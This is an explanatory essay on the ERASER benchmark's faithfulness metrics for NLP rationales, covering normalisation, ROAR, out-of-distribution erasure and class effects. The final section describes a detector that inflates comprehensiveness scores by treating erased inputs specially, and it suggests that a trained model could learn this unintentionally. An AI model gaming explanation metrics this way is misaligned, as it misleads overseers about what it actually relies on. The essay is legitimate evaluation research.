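In Salesforce's announcement of the benchmark, DeYoung and colleagues wrote that models were "lagging far behind" in explaining their predictions. The overlap scores alone are weak support for this, since a model that can only choose sentences would score badly on BoolQ even if it always found a relevant sentence.

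### Right labels with zero overlap

When trained without human rationales, the joint model scored 0.000 on both IOU F1 and token F1 for MultiRC and CoS-E. But its task scores were almost the same as those of the variant trained with human rationales.

DeYoung and colleagues believe that the selector's training failed in these cases. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that results from the 2016 design vary widely between training runs and are sensitive to its settings, and that the selector tends to choose either the whole text or nothing. Choosing everything would have produced a token F1 of about 0.3 on MultiRC and 0.4 on CoS-E, so a score of zero suggests that the selector chose nothing, or only words that nobody had marked.

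Oddly, the predictor still worked. A model that always gives the same answer can't have an average F1 above 0.5 on a task with two labels, but this one reached 0.652 on MultiRC. On CoS-E, it chose the right answer out of five 47.6% of the time. The predictor must have received some useful text. Perhaps the selector picked unmarked words, such as the answer choices in CoS-E. Or the query may have reached the predictor regardless of the selection, since the model's input is the document followed by the query. In MultiRC, the query contains the question and the candidate answer, which might be enough for a fair guess.

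On Evidence Inference, the joint model had a task score of 0.461 in the final version, again with zero overlap. Lehman and colleagues had earlier trained a network on the prompt alone, without the article, and it scored 0.472. The prompt itself contains clues, because some kinds of treatment produce significant results more often than others. The joint model's score therefore gives no reason to think that it learned anything from the article, and neither does the sentence pipeline's 0.475. BERT-to-BERT's 0.700 is much more convincing, and it is close to the 0.739 that Lehman and colleagues got by giving an older network the human-marked evidence directly.

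If the query did bypass the selector, the joint model would not be faithful by design on the question-answering tasks. A reader would see an empty rationale next to a prediction based on the question. DeYoung and colleagues exempt the model from the faithfulness scores because they assume it is faithful by design.

### Did training on human rationales help?

DeYoung and colleagues observe that training the joint model on human rationales generally improved its agreement with people. IOU F1 rose on all four datasets for which the preprint has results both with and without this training, with the largest gain on e-SNLI, from 0.261 to 0.693. The human rationales also seem to have kept the selector from breaking down on MultiRC and CoS-E.

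The film reviews are a partial exception. With training on human rationales, IOU F1 rose from 0.012 to 0.124, but token F1 fell from 0.322 to 0.285. The variant trained on labels alone probably selected widely scattered tokens, since its token F1 was no better than highlighting everything would score. Training on human rationales seems to have made the selections more compact without finding more of the evidence, perhaps because the training reviews are marked more sparsely than the test reviews.

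Teaching the models which words people consider important barely changed their task scores: +0.014 on e-SNLI, +0.003 on MultiRC, +0.001 on CoS-E and −0.006 on the film reviews. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* also reports mixed effects on accuracy. In the 2007 experiment on film reviews, human rationales raised accuracy by almost four points, but that classifier was much simpler and had more room to improve.

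The joint model also had higher task scores than BERT-to-BERT on the film reviews and MultiRC. DeYoung and colleagues suspected that BERT-to-BERT scored lower because it was restricted to whole sentences. That is plausible for the film reviews, where opinions are spread over many phrases, but less so for MultiRC, where the variant with zero overlap also beat BERT-to-BERT, by 0.652 to 0.610.

### One classifier, several sets of importance scores

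For soft scoring, DeYoung and colleagues trained one ordinary classifier per dataset, with access to the full text. They scored the tokens by attention and by gradients, and the final version of the paper added LIME and random scores. Because all the methods explain the same classifier, they all have the same task score, and any difference in faithfulness comes from how they rank the tokens.

The classifier for the film reviews, MultiRC, CoS-E and e-SNLI uses BERT with a recurrent network (an LSTM) on top. BERT can take only 512 tokens at a time, fewer than an average film review contains, so it processes longer texts in pieces and the LSTM connects them. For Evidence Inference, BoolQ and FEVER, the classifier uses GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors, instead of BERT.

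In the preprint, gradients scored better than attention on comprehensiveness for all seven datasets and on sufficiency for four. Attention scored higher for six datasets on AUPRC, which measures how well the ranking agrees with human marks. DeYoung and colleagues therefore took the results to mean that attention agrees better with people while gradients are more faithful.

In the final version of the ERASER paper, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.437 on e-SNLI, compared with 0.105 for attention and 0.081 for random scores. Deleting the words with the most attention lowered the classifier's confidence only slightly more than deleting words at random. The small difference wasn't due to a bad classifier, since the classifier's task score in the preprint was 0.960.

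But attention wasn't more plausible on e-SNLI or FEVER either. LIME had a higher AUPRC than attention on both, and in the preprint even gradients beat attention on e-SNLI, by 0.418 to 0.394. On these datasets, there was no trade-off between agreeing with people and being faithful.

### Attention's suspicious lead on long texts

Attention's largest leads in AUPRC were on the three datasets with GloVe classifiers. In the preprint, it beat gradients by 0.506 to 0.020 on Evidence Inference, 0.525 to 0.072 on BoolQ and 0.617 to 0.271 on FEVER. Taken at face value, the Evidence Inference score would mean that attention is remarkably good at finding the one or two sentences that matter in an article of nearly 5,000 tokens. That would be surprising, because when Lehman and colleagues trained attention on the marked evidence in this dataset, less than 14% of the attention ended up on it.

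There may be a simpler explanation. Suppose a method gives every token the same score. The only possible cut-off then selects the whole text, with a recall of 1 and a precision of m, the share of the text that people marked. The code that ferret uses for AUPRC adds a standard starting point with a recall of 0 and a precision of 1, and connects the two with a straight line. The area under that line is

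(1 + m) / 2

On the validation data, this comes to 0.507 for Evidence Inference, 0.536 for BoolQ and 0.608 for FEVER. Attention scored about the same, at 0.506, 0.525 and 0.617. If ERASER's code draws the curve in the same way, a method that can't distinguish one word from another would do about as well as attention.

This is an inference from the numbers, and no published analysis seems to confirm it. But it would also explain why attention's comprehensiveness on these three datasets was 0.001, −0.001 and −0.011. If the weights were nearly all tied, the "top" tokens would be arbitrary, and deleting them would have little effect.

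Without these three datasets, the evidence for attention's plausibility is weak. In the preprint, attention led gradients by 0.026 on the film reviews, 0.022 on CoS-E and 0.016 on MultiRC, and trailed them on e-SNLI. On CoS-E, its AUPRC of 0.607 was also barely above the 0.594 for random scores.

### Classifiers with little to explain

The faithfulness results on long texts have a related weakness. The preprint's classifier for Evidence Inference scored 0.428 on the task, lower than the 0.472 that Lehman and colleagues' network scored without seeing the article. The classifier probably made little use of the article. If so, even a perfect explanation couldn't identify words in the article that mattered to the prediction.

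The deletion test results fit this interpretation. For Evidence Inference, the preprint reports the effect of deleting the top 20% of tokens, or about 950 in an average article. The classifier's confidence fell by 0.001 when the tokens were chosen by attention scores and by 0.009 when they were chosen by gradients. Gradients did better, but by too little to help anyone choose between the methods.

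The test can still be useful when the classifier's task score is mediocre. The MultiRC classifier scored only 0.655, yet its confidence fell by 0.145 when the tokens ranked highest by attention were deleted, and by 0.164 when gradients were used to rank them. The test does require a classifier that responds to the text, and random scores are a simple way to check this. If deleting random words has about the same effect as deleting the words a method ranks highest, the result doesn't show whether the method failed or the classifier was ignoring the text. The preprint had no such check, so adding random scores was one of the most useful changes in the final version.

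## Comparing faithfulness scores across models, classes and datasets

ERASER's soft-scoring results compare explanation methods on one classifier per dataset, but researchers also compare scores between classifiers. For example, *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) compares versions of BERT trained on many languages with versions trained on one, and reports average gaps in comprehensiveness of up to 0.2. Such comparisons assume that a given score means the same thing for both models.

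### The same rationales under four models

Carton and colleagues tested the assumption by keeping the rationales fixed and changing the model. They used human rationales from six datasets. Four are in ERASER: the film reviews, FEVER, MultiRC and e-SNLI. The fifth is the set of Wikipedia comments with highlighted personal attacks, and the sixth is the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of short snippets from film reviews. SST had no highlighted rationales, but people had rated the sentiment of every phrase, so Carton and colleagues counted a phrase as part of the rationale if its rating was stronger than that of any phrase inside it.

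They trained four kinds of model on each dataset: logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word; random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees; LSTMs; and RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. RoBERTa was the most accurate on all six datasets. Like Chrysostomou and Aletras, they subtract the fall in confidence from 1 to get sufficiency, so a higher value is better for both scores.

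In five of the six datasets, the human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests. But their comprehensiveness was between 0.3 and 0.5 for RoBERTa and very low for the two older kinds of model. The rationales were identical for every model, so these differences can only come from the models.

Low confidence probably explains much of the pattern. On SST, logistic regression often gave its answer a probability of only 0.5 to 0.7. Suppose it gives a snippet a 0.60 probability of being positive and would give an empty text 0.52. Unless the rationale points towards the opposite answer, that probability can fall by only about 0.08. Sufficiency will then be at least 0.92 and comprehensiveness at most 0.08, whichever words people marked, whereas the probability can fall much further for a model that starts at 0.99.

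Scores can differ between two versions of the same model. When Carton and colleagues scored RoBERTa after each pass through the training data, its accuracy settled after the first pass, but some scores, such as sufficiency on FEVER, kept changing. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) reports that models with the same architecture and similar accuracy can get very different scores just because their training started from different random numbers. A small lead for one model over another may therefore disappear if someone retrains both.

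### Models that answer before reading anything

A single model's scores also differ between classes. For RoBERTa, sufficiency was fairly even across classes except in e-SNLI, but comprehensiveness varied sharply in the Wikipedia comments, the film reviews, MultiRC and FEVER.

The Wikipedia comments are the extreme case. Most contain no attack, and a model can learn to predict "no attack" unless the text contains an insult. Suppose it gives "no attack" a probability of 0.98 for the comment "Thanks, I have fixed the date" and 0.97 for an empty text. Annotators marked nothing in this comment, so the rationale is empty. Keeping only the rationale leaves an empty text, so the probability falls by 0.01 and sufficiency is 0.99. Deleting the rationale changes nothing, so comprehensiveness is 0. Sufficiency is high because the model predicts "no attack" by default. In a real example from the paper,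 a polite comment with nothing marked had a sufficiency of 0.971 and a comprehensiveness of 0.

FEVER has a subtler version of the problem. Deleting the evidence lowered RoBERTa's confidence more for refuted claims than for supported ones. Perhaps other sentences from the article can't replace refuting evidence as easily. But if the model tends to predict "supported" by default, its confidence in that label will also fall less when the evidence is deleted.

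*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) found similar differences between classes for models that classify sequences of measurements rather than text. It proposes a score that penalizes inconsistency between classes. This penalty lowered most of the results, especially those that had looked best.

### Normalising by the null difference

Carton and colleagues propose measuring each fall in confidence against the largest fall one would expect for that model and text. They call this the null difference, N. In the notation used for ERASER's scores, with ∅ for the empty text,

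N = max(0, m(x)ⱼ − m(∅)ⱼ)

Their versions of the two scores, before normalisation, are

- sufficiency: S(r) = 1 − max(0, m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ)
- comprehensiveness: C(r) = max(0, m(x)ⱼ − m(x without r)ⱼ)

An empty rationale has a sufficiency of 1 − N, and no rationale should do much worse. A rationale that covers the whole text has a comprehensiveness of N, and no rationale should do much better. Rescaling each score so that it runs from 0 to 1 between these limits gives

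- normalised sufficiency = (S(r) − S(∅)) / (1 − S(∅)) = (S(r) − (1 − N)) / N
- normalised comprehensiveness = C(r) / N

Any result outside the range from 0 to 1 is set to the nearer end.

Suppose a model's confidence is 0.90 on the full text, 0.80 on an empty text, 0.85 on the rationale alone and 0.86 without the rationale. The null difference, which is how much the full text raises confidence over an empty one, is 0.10. Sufficiency is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, and comprehensiveness is 0.04, so the rationale looks nearly perfect by the first score and nearly worthless by the second. After normalisation, sufficiency is (0.95 − 0.90) / 0.10 = 0.5 and comprehensiveness is 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.4. The rationale alone accounts for half of the 0.10 rise in confidence, and deleting it removes two fifths of the rise.

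Normalisation made several class differences easier to interpret. The sufficiency of "no attack" rationales dropped sharply, as it should for highlights that are mostly empty. The gap in comprehensiveness between supported and refuted claims in FEVER mostly closed, so the model's default answer had probably caused it. In the film reviews and MultiRC, rationales for the negative class remained more comprehensive than those for the positive class, and a default answer can't explain this difference.

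The method works poorly when N is small. If the model's confidence is 0.98 on the full text and 0.97 on an empty one, a change of half a percentage point moves the normalised score by 0.5. If the two confidences are equal, the formula divides by zero. Carton and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem with logistic regression on SST, where the model's low confidence produced small null differences and very high normalised scores. Before normalisation, a low-confidence model's rationales appear more sufficient and less comprehensive than they are. After normalisation, they can score very well on both measures even though the words barely changed the model's confidence.

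Later papers also define "no information" differently. Carton and colleagues delete the tokens, while Chrysostomou and Aletras use a sequence of zeros, as does *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023). A model may respond differently to these two inputs, so two papers can report "normalised comprehensiveness" on different scales.

### Testing accuracy on rationales alone

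A fall in confidence doesn't show whether the model gets more answers wrong, so Carton and colleagues measured RoBERTa's accuracy in three set-ups. In the first, they trained and tested it on full texts. In the second, they trained it on full texts and tested it on rationales alone. In the third, they used rationales alone for both, so the model had already seen fragments in training.

In four of the six datasets, at least one of the rationale-only set-ups was more accurate than using full texts, which the researchers had not expected. Sufficiency predicted these results poorly. MultiRC and SST had almost the same sufficiency, about 0.85, but switching the ordinary model from full texts to rationales raised its accuracy on MultiRC and lowered it on SST.

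One reason is that sufficiency depends on the model's confidence in its original answer. If the model answers a MultiRC question wrongly from the full paragraph but correctly from the marked sentences alone, the rationale scores poorly on sufficiency because the model's answer changed.

Training on rationales did better than the second set-up on four datasets, most clearly on e-SNLI. Carton and colleagues consider the human rationales strong for FEVER, MultiRC and the film reviews, mixed for e-SNLI, and poor for SST and the Wikipedia comments. The result for the Wikipedia comments is less certain because only 1,049 comments have rationales.

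Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, repeated the test with BERT and found a problem with each way of running it. A model trained only on full texts may perform poorly on fragments, which makes the rationales look worse than they are. A model trained on rationales may learn the label from how annotators highlighted the text. In e-SNLI, for example, annotators could highlight words only in the second sentence of a neutral pair, so an unmarked first sentence is a clue that the label is neutral. Accuracy on e-SNLI rose to nearly 100% after training on rationales, probably because of this kind of leakage. Carton, Kanoria and Tan suggest that the true value of the rationales lies between the two results.

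On MultiRC, an ordinary BERT model was right 68% of the time on full texts and 74% on rationales alone. About a quarter of its errors on rationales were cases it got right with the full text. Using rationales alone therefore corrected about 13% of all answers but made about 7% wrong.

Carton, Kanoria and Tan then dropped marked tokens from the MultiRC rationales. The rationales kept their advantage over full texts until about 40% of those tokens were gone. Adding the same number of unmarked tokens did this model much less harm. Token F1 weights precision and recall equally, so it can't distinguish a harmless error from a damaging one.

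Retraining can show what a new model learns from the marked words, but the original model may have used others. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) still prefer retraining with the important features kept to the more common practice of retraining with them deleted. When they are deleted, the new model can learn from evidence that the original ignored, which makes a faithful explanation look poor. To stay closer to the original model, they propose retraining only its last part.

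### Fidelity curves

A single score doesn't show why a rationale did well or badly. Carton and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean sufficiency and comprehensiveness together. Their fidelity curves show how both scores change as a rationale shrinks. To plot these curves, they remove 5% of the rationale's tokens at random, then 10%, and so on up to 100%, and average the normalised scores over several random draws. Removed tokens go back into the rest of the text, so they are included when the model is run on the text without the rationale.

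The two invented reviews used earlier to compare the scores show how to read the curves. Where either "dull" or "dreary" is enough, dropping "dull" leaves the rationale sufficient, but comprehensiveness collapses because "dull" is now in the remaining text. Where the model needs the whole phrase "fell flat", dropping "fell" makes the rationale insufficient, but comprehensiveness holds up because neither part of the text contains the full phrase. Carton and colleagues distinguish four patterns:

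| Sufficiency falls | Comprehensiveness falls | What the rationale is like |
|---|---|---|
| slowly | quickly | redundant, as with "dull" and "dreary" |
| quickly | slowly | made of words that depend on each other, as in "fell flat" |
| slowly | slowly | padded with irrelevant words |
| quickly | quickly | brief, with each word informative by itself |

The rationales for the film reviews, SST and the Wikipedia comments were redundant, which makes sense because a negative review usually contains more than one complaint. Those for MultiRC and e-SNLI consisted of words that depend on each other, which fits MultiRC's rule that answering each question must require several sentences. For FEVER, both scores fell quickly. Carton and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant words, but by their own scheme it indicates that the rationales are brief.

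No fixed boundary separates "quickly" from "slowly" on the curves, and six datasets are too few to separate the effect of the task from that of the annotation rules. Rationales in MultiRC are whole sentences, and removing random words breaks their grammar, so some of the apparent dependence may arise because the model works better on grammatical sentences.

### Are the annotations or the scores at fault?

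ERASER uses human rationales as the reference for plausibility, but they often don't do well on the faithfulness scores. A method that reproduced the human rationales exactly would have a comprehensiveness of only 0.3 to 0.5 on RoBERTa, so agreeing with people can lower a method's faithfulness score.

A low sufficiency score is sometimes the result of a faulty annotation. The human rationale for a FEVER claim about the release year of the album *No Way Out* left out the album's title, and its sufficiency was 0.005. But an e-SNLI rationale scored 0.002 even though the annotation was fine. The annotator marked "sits" in one sentence and "laying" in the other to explain a contradiction, and the model had apparently not learned that a person who is sitting isn't lying down. The two scores are almost the same, so you have to read the examples to tell which one is the annotator's mistake. For the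 polite Wikipedia comment with nothing marked, the problem was the score itself.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, measured the sufficiency of human rationales on six datasets with four models, including BERT and ModernBERT. They kept ERASER's sign convention, so lower scores are better. BERT's average score was above zero across the tasks, while ModernBERT's was generally below zero, meaning that it was more confident with the rationale alone than with the full text. On e-SNLI, BERT differed greatly from the other three models. Kamp and colleagues suggest calling the score "contextual impact", because it measures how much the words outside the rationale add to the model's confidence.

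Models tended to be more accurate on the examples with the worst sufficiency scores, although Kamp and colleagues had expected them to do better when the rationale was sufficient by itself. For one version of BERT, trained to attend to the human rationales, accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the worst-scoring tenth of examples than on the best-scoring tenth. The formula may produce part of this effect because it tracks the probability of the correct label. That probability can only fall a long way if it starts high, and when it starts high the model is usually right.

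They also compared two ways of combining annotators' marks on HateXplain, the collection of hateful and offensive posts. For all four models, keeping every word that any annotator marked gave better sufficiency than keeping only the words that all of them marked. Kamp and colleagues suggest that the disputed words may be informative, but longer rationales usually score better on sufficiency anyway.

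### Normalized AOPC

The null difference corrects for where a model's confidence starts and ends, but not for how the model's reliance is spread across the words. This matters when researchers average the scores over many rationale lengths. Edin and colleagues show the problem with two simple models that add up the contributions of four words. The contributions are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in one model and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the other. Both outputs fall from 1 to 0 when all the words are removed, so the null difference is 1 for both.

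Suppose an explanation ranks the words perfectly. Deleting them in that order produces falls of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 in the first model, an average of 0.75. In the second, the falls are 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, an average of 0.90. The second model gets the better comprehensiveness score only because it relies on fewer words.

Real models differ even more. On short Yelp reviews, the highest comprehensiveness any ranking could achieve was about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model and 0.8 for a BERT model. A score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compare such averages across models, and they argue that those studies' conclusions may need re-examining.

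Their Normalized AOPC finds the lowest and highest averages that any order of deletion can produce for a given model and text, and rescales the score to that range:

normalised score = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Both simple models then get a comprehensiveness of 1. For texts of up to 12 words, a computer can try every order. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds the order one word at a time and keeps only the most promising candidates at each step. Keeping five candidates was enough on four of their five main datasets, but AG News, a collection of news articles, needed 1,000.

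They applied this to twelve models and eight explanation methods. The table shows Kendall's rank correlation between the rankings before and after normalisation, where 1 means the order did not change.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
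| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation often changed the order of the models considerably but mostly preserved the order of explanation methods within a model. For one model and one text, it rescales every method's score by the same two limits, so the methods' order can't change. Their order can change only when scores are averaged over many texts, because normalisation gives more weight to texts with a narrow range. ERASER's comparisons of attention, gradients and LIME on a single classifier are therefore fairly safe from this criticism.

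Some differences between models remained. On Yelp, the best explanation method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for one BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same film reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that the methods' simplifying assumptions, such as treating words as independent, suit RoBERTa less well, but they haven't tested this.

The main drawback is that the method is slow. A 512-token text took about 10 minutes on a powerful graphics processor, and the number of predictions grows with the square of the length. An average Evidence Inference article would therefore take more than 14 hours, even if each prediction took no longer than it does on a short text. The method also needs a ranking of the words, so it can't directly score human highlights, which mark words without ranking them.

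### Normalised scores in recent work

Researchers still use several scales. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* counts how often the model's answer changes instead of measuring its confidence. This removes the problem of underconfident and overconfident models, though a model that answers "no attack" by default would still rarely change its answer. Edin and colleagues expect measures based on changed answers to favour models that rely on few words, just as AOPC does.

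*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) applied the null-difference scores to a model that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. The best method, MaRC, had a normalised sufficiency of 0.61 and a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.78. Random scores reached 0.25 and 0.45, so a result above zero can be no better than chance, and a random baseline is still necessary.

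MaRC also searches for rationales that are sufficient and comprehensive, so it has an advantage on scores that measure those properties. It beat the method of Chrysostomou and Aletras on both normalised scores, but did worse than that method when Namazov and colleagues instead deleted the top tokens and retrained the model. Plain attention ranked first in the retraining test.

A legal expert judged MaRC's rationales for ten cases and found that in seven they neither supported a violation nor gave enough information to establish one. Many were fragments, such as dates and clauses cut off in the middle. This doesn't contradict the faithfulness scores, since the model may have relied on such fragments. But normalising the scores doesn't make a rationale useful to a lawyer, and ten cases are too few to say how often the expert's judgement and the scores would differ.

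## Whether erasing words reveals what a model relied on

ERASER's faithfulness scores depend on the argument that if deleting certain words lowers a model's confidence, the model relied on those words when given the full text. The argument assumes that the deletion changes nothing else that matters.

The first premise is a measurement, but the second is less secure because deleting words also changes what kind of text the model reads. Deleting "the pacing is miserable" from the fishing village review leaves the sentence "The photography is handsome, but and the ending makes no sense." The model may lose confidence because some of the evidence is gone, or because its training data contained nothing like this sentence. The problem is worse for sufficiency, where the model may have to classify a review consisting only of the word "village".

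### Retraining after removal

Inputs unlike a model's training data are called out-of-distribution. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much such inputs can distort a deletion test, using photographs instead of text. The image classifier was right 76.68% of the time on ImageNet, a large labeled collection. When a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph were replaced with an average color, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new classifier trained on photographs altered in this way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the useful information. The first classifier must therefore have failed mainly because the altered photographs were unfamiliar.

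Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). They remove the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest from every training and test image, train new classifiers from scratch, and measure how far accuracy falls. Removing the pixels a good method picks should lower accuracy more than removing pixels at random, but several popular methods, including plain gradients, did no better than random.

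They also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative about the label. They removed the uninformative features first, which is the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so this ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy fell only once they started removing the informative features.

This result may not favor ROAR as clearly as it seems to. The formula used to generate the data gave all 16 features the same background noise, so the original model could use the "useless" features to subtract that noise from the informative ones. If it did, it relied on them, and the test without retraining was right about that model. ROAR was right about which features a new model needs.

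Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR tests a different model from the one being explained. They argue that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. That doesn't follow if the original model ignored useful evidence. Suppose a classifier relies on the word "village" and ignores complaints about pacing. An explanation that highlights the complaints would do well under ROAR, because removing them would make a retrained classifier less accurate, even though the original classifier didn't use them.

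Retraining has other drawbacks. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) object that it takes a lot of computation and leaks the correct label. If an explanation method removes different kinds of words from positive and negative reviews, the retrained model can predict the label from the gaps alone. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR's results.

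### Scores that depend on the random seed

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) say Hooker and colleagues' argument isn't strong enough. They say that when a single trained model's confidence falls, the cause is clear, because replacing the words changed the prediction. A model familiar with text with words erased might have behaved differently, but it would be a different model.

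Hase and colleagues' own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but training on that data does little to determine how the model treats erased texts. Its behaviour on them depends instead on factors such as the random numbers used at the start of training, the settings of the training program, and assumptions built into the model beforehand. Borrowing a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, they call explanations based on this behaviour "socially misaligned", because the explanations convey a different kind of information than people expect.

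Their example is a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To erase a word, the researcher replaces it with MASK, a special token that stands for a missing word. Every input then becomes the same single MASK token, which never appeared in the sentiment training. Suppose the model gives "dreadful" a 0.95 probability of being negative. If it gives MASK a probability of 0.50, comprehensiveness is 0.45. If a model from another training run also gives "dreadful" 0.95 but gives MASK 0.90, comprehensiveness is 0.05. The scores differ even though both models may have learned the same thing about "dreadful".

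I think this objection is better than the general complaint about unfamiliar text because it identifies what goes wrong. The measured fall is real, but part of it comes from how the model happened to be trained, and the size of that part varies. A long review with one word missing is still mostly a normal review, but a sufficiency test that keeps 1% of the text leaves something close to the lone MASK.

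The drop in accuracy also depends on how researchers erase the words. Hase and colleagues compared five methods on BERT and RoBERTa models, removing the same random words with each. Accuracy fell least when they replaced words with MASK or blocked the model's attention to them. Deleting words, as ERASER does, lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on film-review snippets by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention. Replacing the numbers that represent a word with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using MASK.

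"The text without these words" can mean several things, and each gives a different score. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that importance scores are meaningful only relative to assumptions such as how words are erased, and that researchers should report those assumptions. Researchers who give a comprehensiveness score should at least say how they erased the words.

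### Making erased text familiar

To address this, Hase and colleagues add erased texts to the training data. Each training example gets a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy on full texts by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. On texts with words removed, accuracy was up to 22.9 points higher than for ordinary models, and the method of erasing words made little difference.

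Training models on erased texts changed the faithfulness scores a lot. Hase and colleagues tried many random rationales for each text and kept the best-scoring one. On BoolQ, these rationales averaged a comprehensiveness of 0.56 for ordinary models and 0.32 for models trained on erased texts. On SNLI, the sentence pairs behind e-SNLI, sufficiency worsened from −0.02 to 0.15. They conclude that unfamiliar inputs had made good scores too easy to get, because a search could readily find some fragment that pushed an ordinary model's confidence close to 0 or 1.

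The sufficiency result supports this well. A model trained on fragments should handle them better, so one would otherwise expect its sufficiency to improve. The fall in comprehensiveness is more ambiguous. Training on fragments may teach a model to use whatever evidence is left, so deleting a few words would affect it less. In that case, the training has changed both what the model relies on and how accurately the test measures it.

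Madsen and colleagues developed the idea further by masking anywhere from 0% to 100% of the tokens in half of each training batch and leaving the other half intact. Their deletion test masks the most important tokens, recalculates the importance of the rest, and repeats. Recalculating helps when evidence is redundant. For example, once "dull" is masked, "dreary" becomes important and is masked next. An explanation counts as faithful only if masking the tokens it ranks as important lowers the model's performance more than masking random tokens does.

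They also check whether the masked texts are familiar to the model. Training masks words at random, but the test masks the particular words an explanation picks out, so the resulting texts could differ. They compare the model's internal values on the texts masked for the test with its values on randomly masked validation texts. This can reveal a mismatch but cannot prove that there is none. They applied the method to RoBERTa on 16 datasets and found that explanation methods based on masking were generally more faithful than those based on gradients.

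A newer kind of language model gets practice with missing words during its main training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model that learns by filling in masked tokens. The share of masked tokens varies from none to all, so the model learns to represent a position with no information. A missing word should therefore be a normal input for this model, though it would still be useful to check the particular gaps that explanations create. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

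Training on erased texts does not help someone who needs to explain a model already in use, because it produces a second model. People raise the same objection to ROAR. This training works best when developers do it before release, so that the model they test is the one people use.

### Raising the scores without changing the explanations

If a model can treat erased texts differently from ordinary ones, someone can exploit the difference. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues did this on ERASER's datasets in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023). The title refers to the principle that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

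They added a BERT model to an existing classifier to detect whether an input is a full review, a rationale on its own, or a review without its rationale. The original classifier handles full reviews as usual. If the input is a rationale for "negative", the program reports a confidence of 1 in "negative", and if it is a review with such a rationale removed, the program reports 0.

The predictions and highlights for ordinary reviews therefore stay the same, but the faithfulness scores change. The table gives the results for the film reviews, with the top 10% of tokens as the rationale. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, so higher is better for both scores.

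| Source of the highlights | Comprehensiveness, before → after | Sufficiency (sign reversed), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | −0.11 → −0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | −0.08 → −0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | −0.01 → 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.06 → 0.12 |

Random highlights with the detector scored far higher on comprehensiveness than LIME without it. The paper reports the same scores for random highlights on BoolQ, which looks like a copying error in one of the two places. But the finding doesn't depend on that row, since the score for random highlights also rose from 0.04 to 0.91 on FEVER.

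Sufficiency improved less than comprehensiveness because it had less room to improve. The original classifier's confidence already averaged 86% when it was given only the highlights of a film review. It still averaged 78% when the classifier was given only the rest of the review, so comprehensiveness could rise much further.

The two scores also limit each other. Let c be the model's confidence on the full text, b its confidence on the rationale alone, and a its confidence without the rationale. Then

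- comprehensiveness = c − a
- sign-reversed sufficiency = b − c
- their sum = b − a

Since a and b are probabilities, the sum can't be more than 1. For example, if the model's confidence on the full text is 0.90, comprehensiveness can be at most 0.90 and reversed sufficiency at most 0.10. Under ERASER's sign convention, the same limit applies to comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. On BoolQ, the detector raised the sum for LIME from 0.16 to the maximum of 1.00.

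The trick works so well because the full-text confidence c cancels out of the formula. Once the model has picked its answer, the combined score depends only on how the model responds to two texts that no ordinary user would give it.

Probably no honest researcher would build such a detector, but a model trained to get good faithfulness scores could learn something similar without anyone intending it. Nobody can add a detector when the comparison is only between explanation methods applied to the same fixed classifier. But ERASER also allows comparisons between whole systems, where each team brings its own classifier, so a high score may come from how the classifier behaves on erased texts instead of from better highlights.

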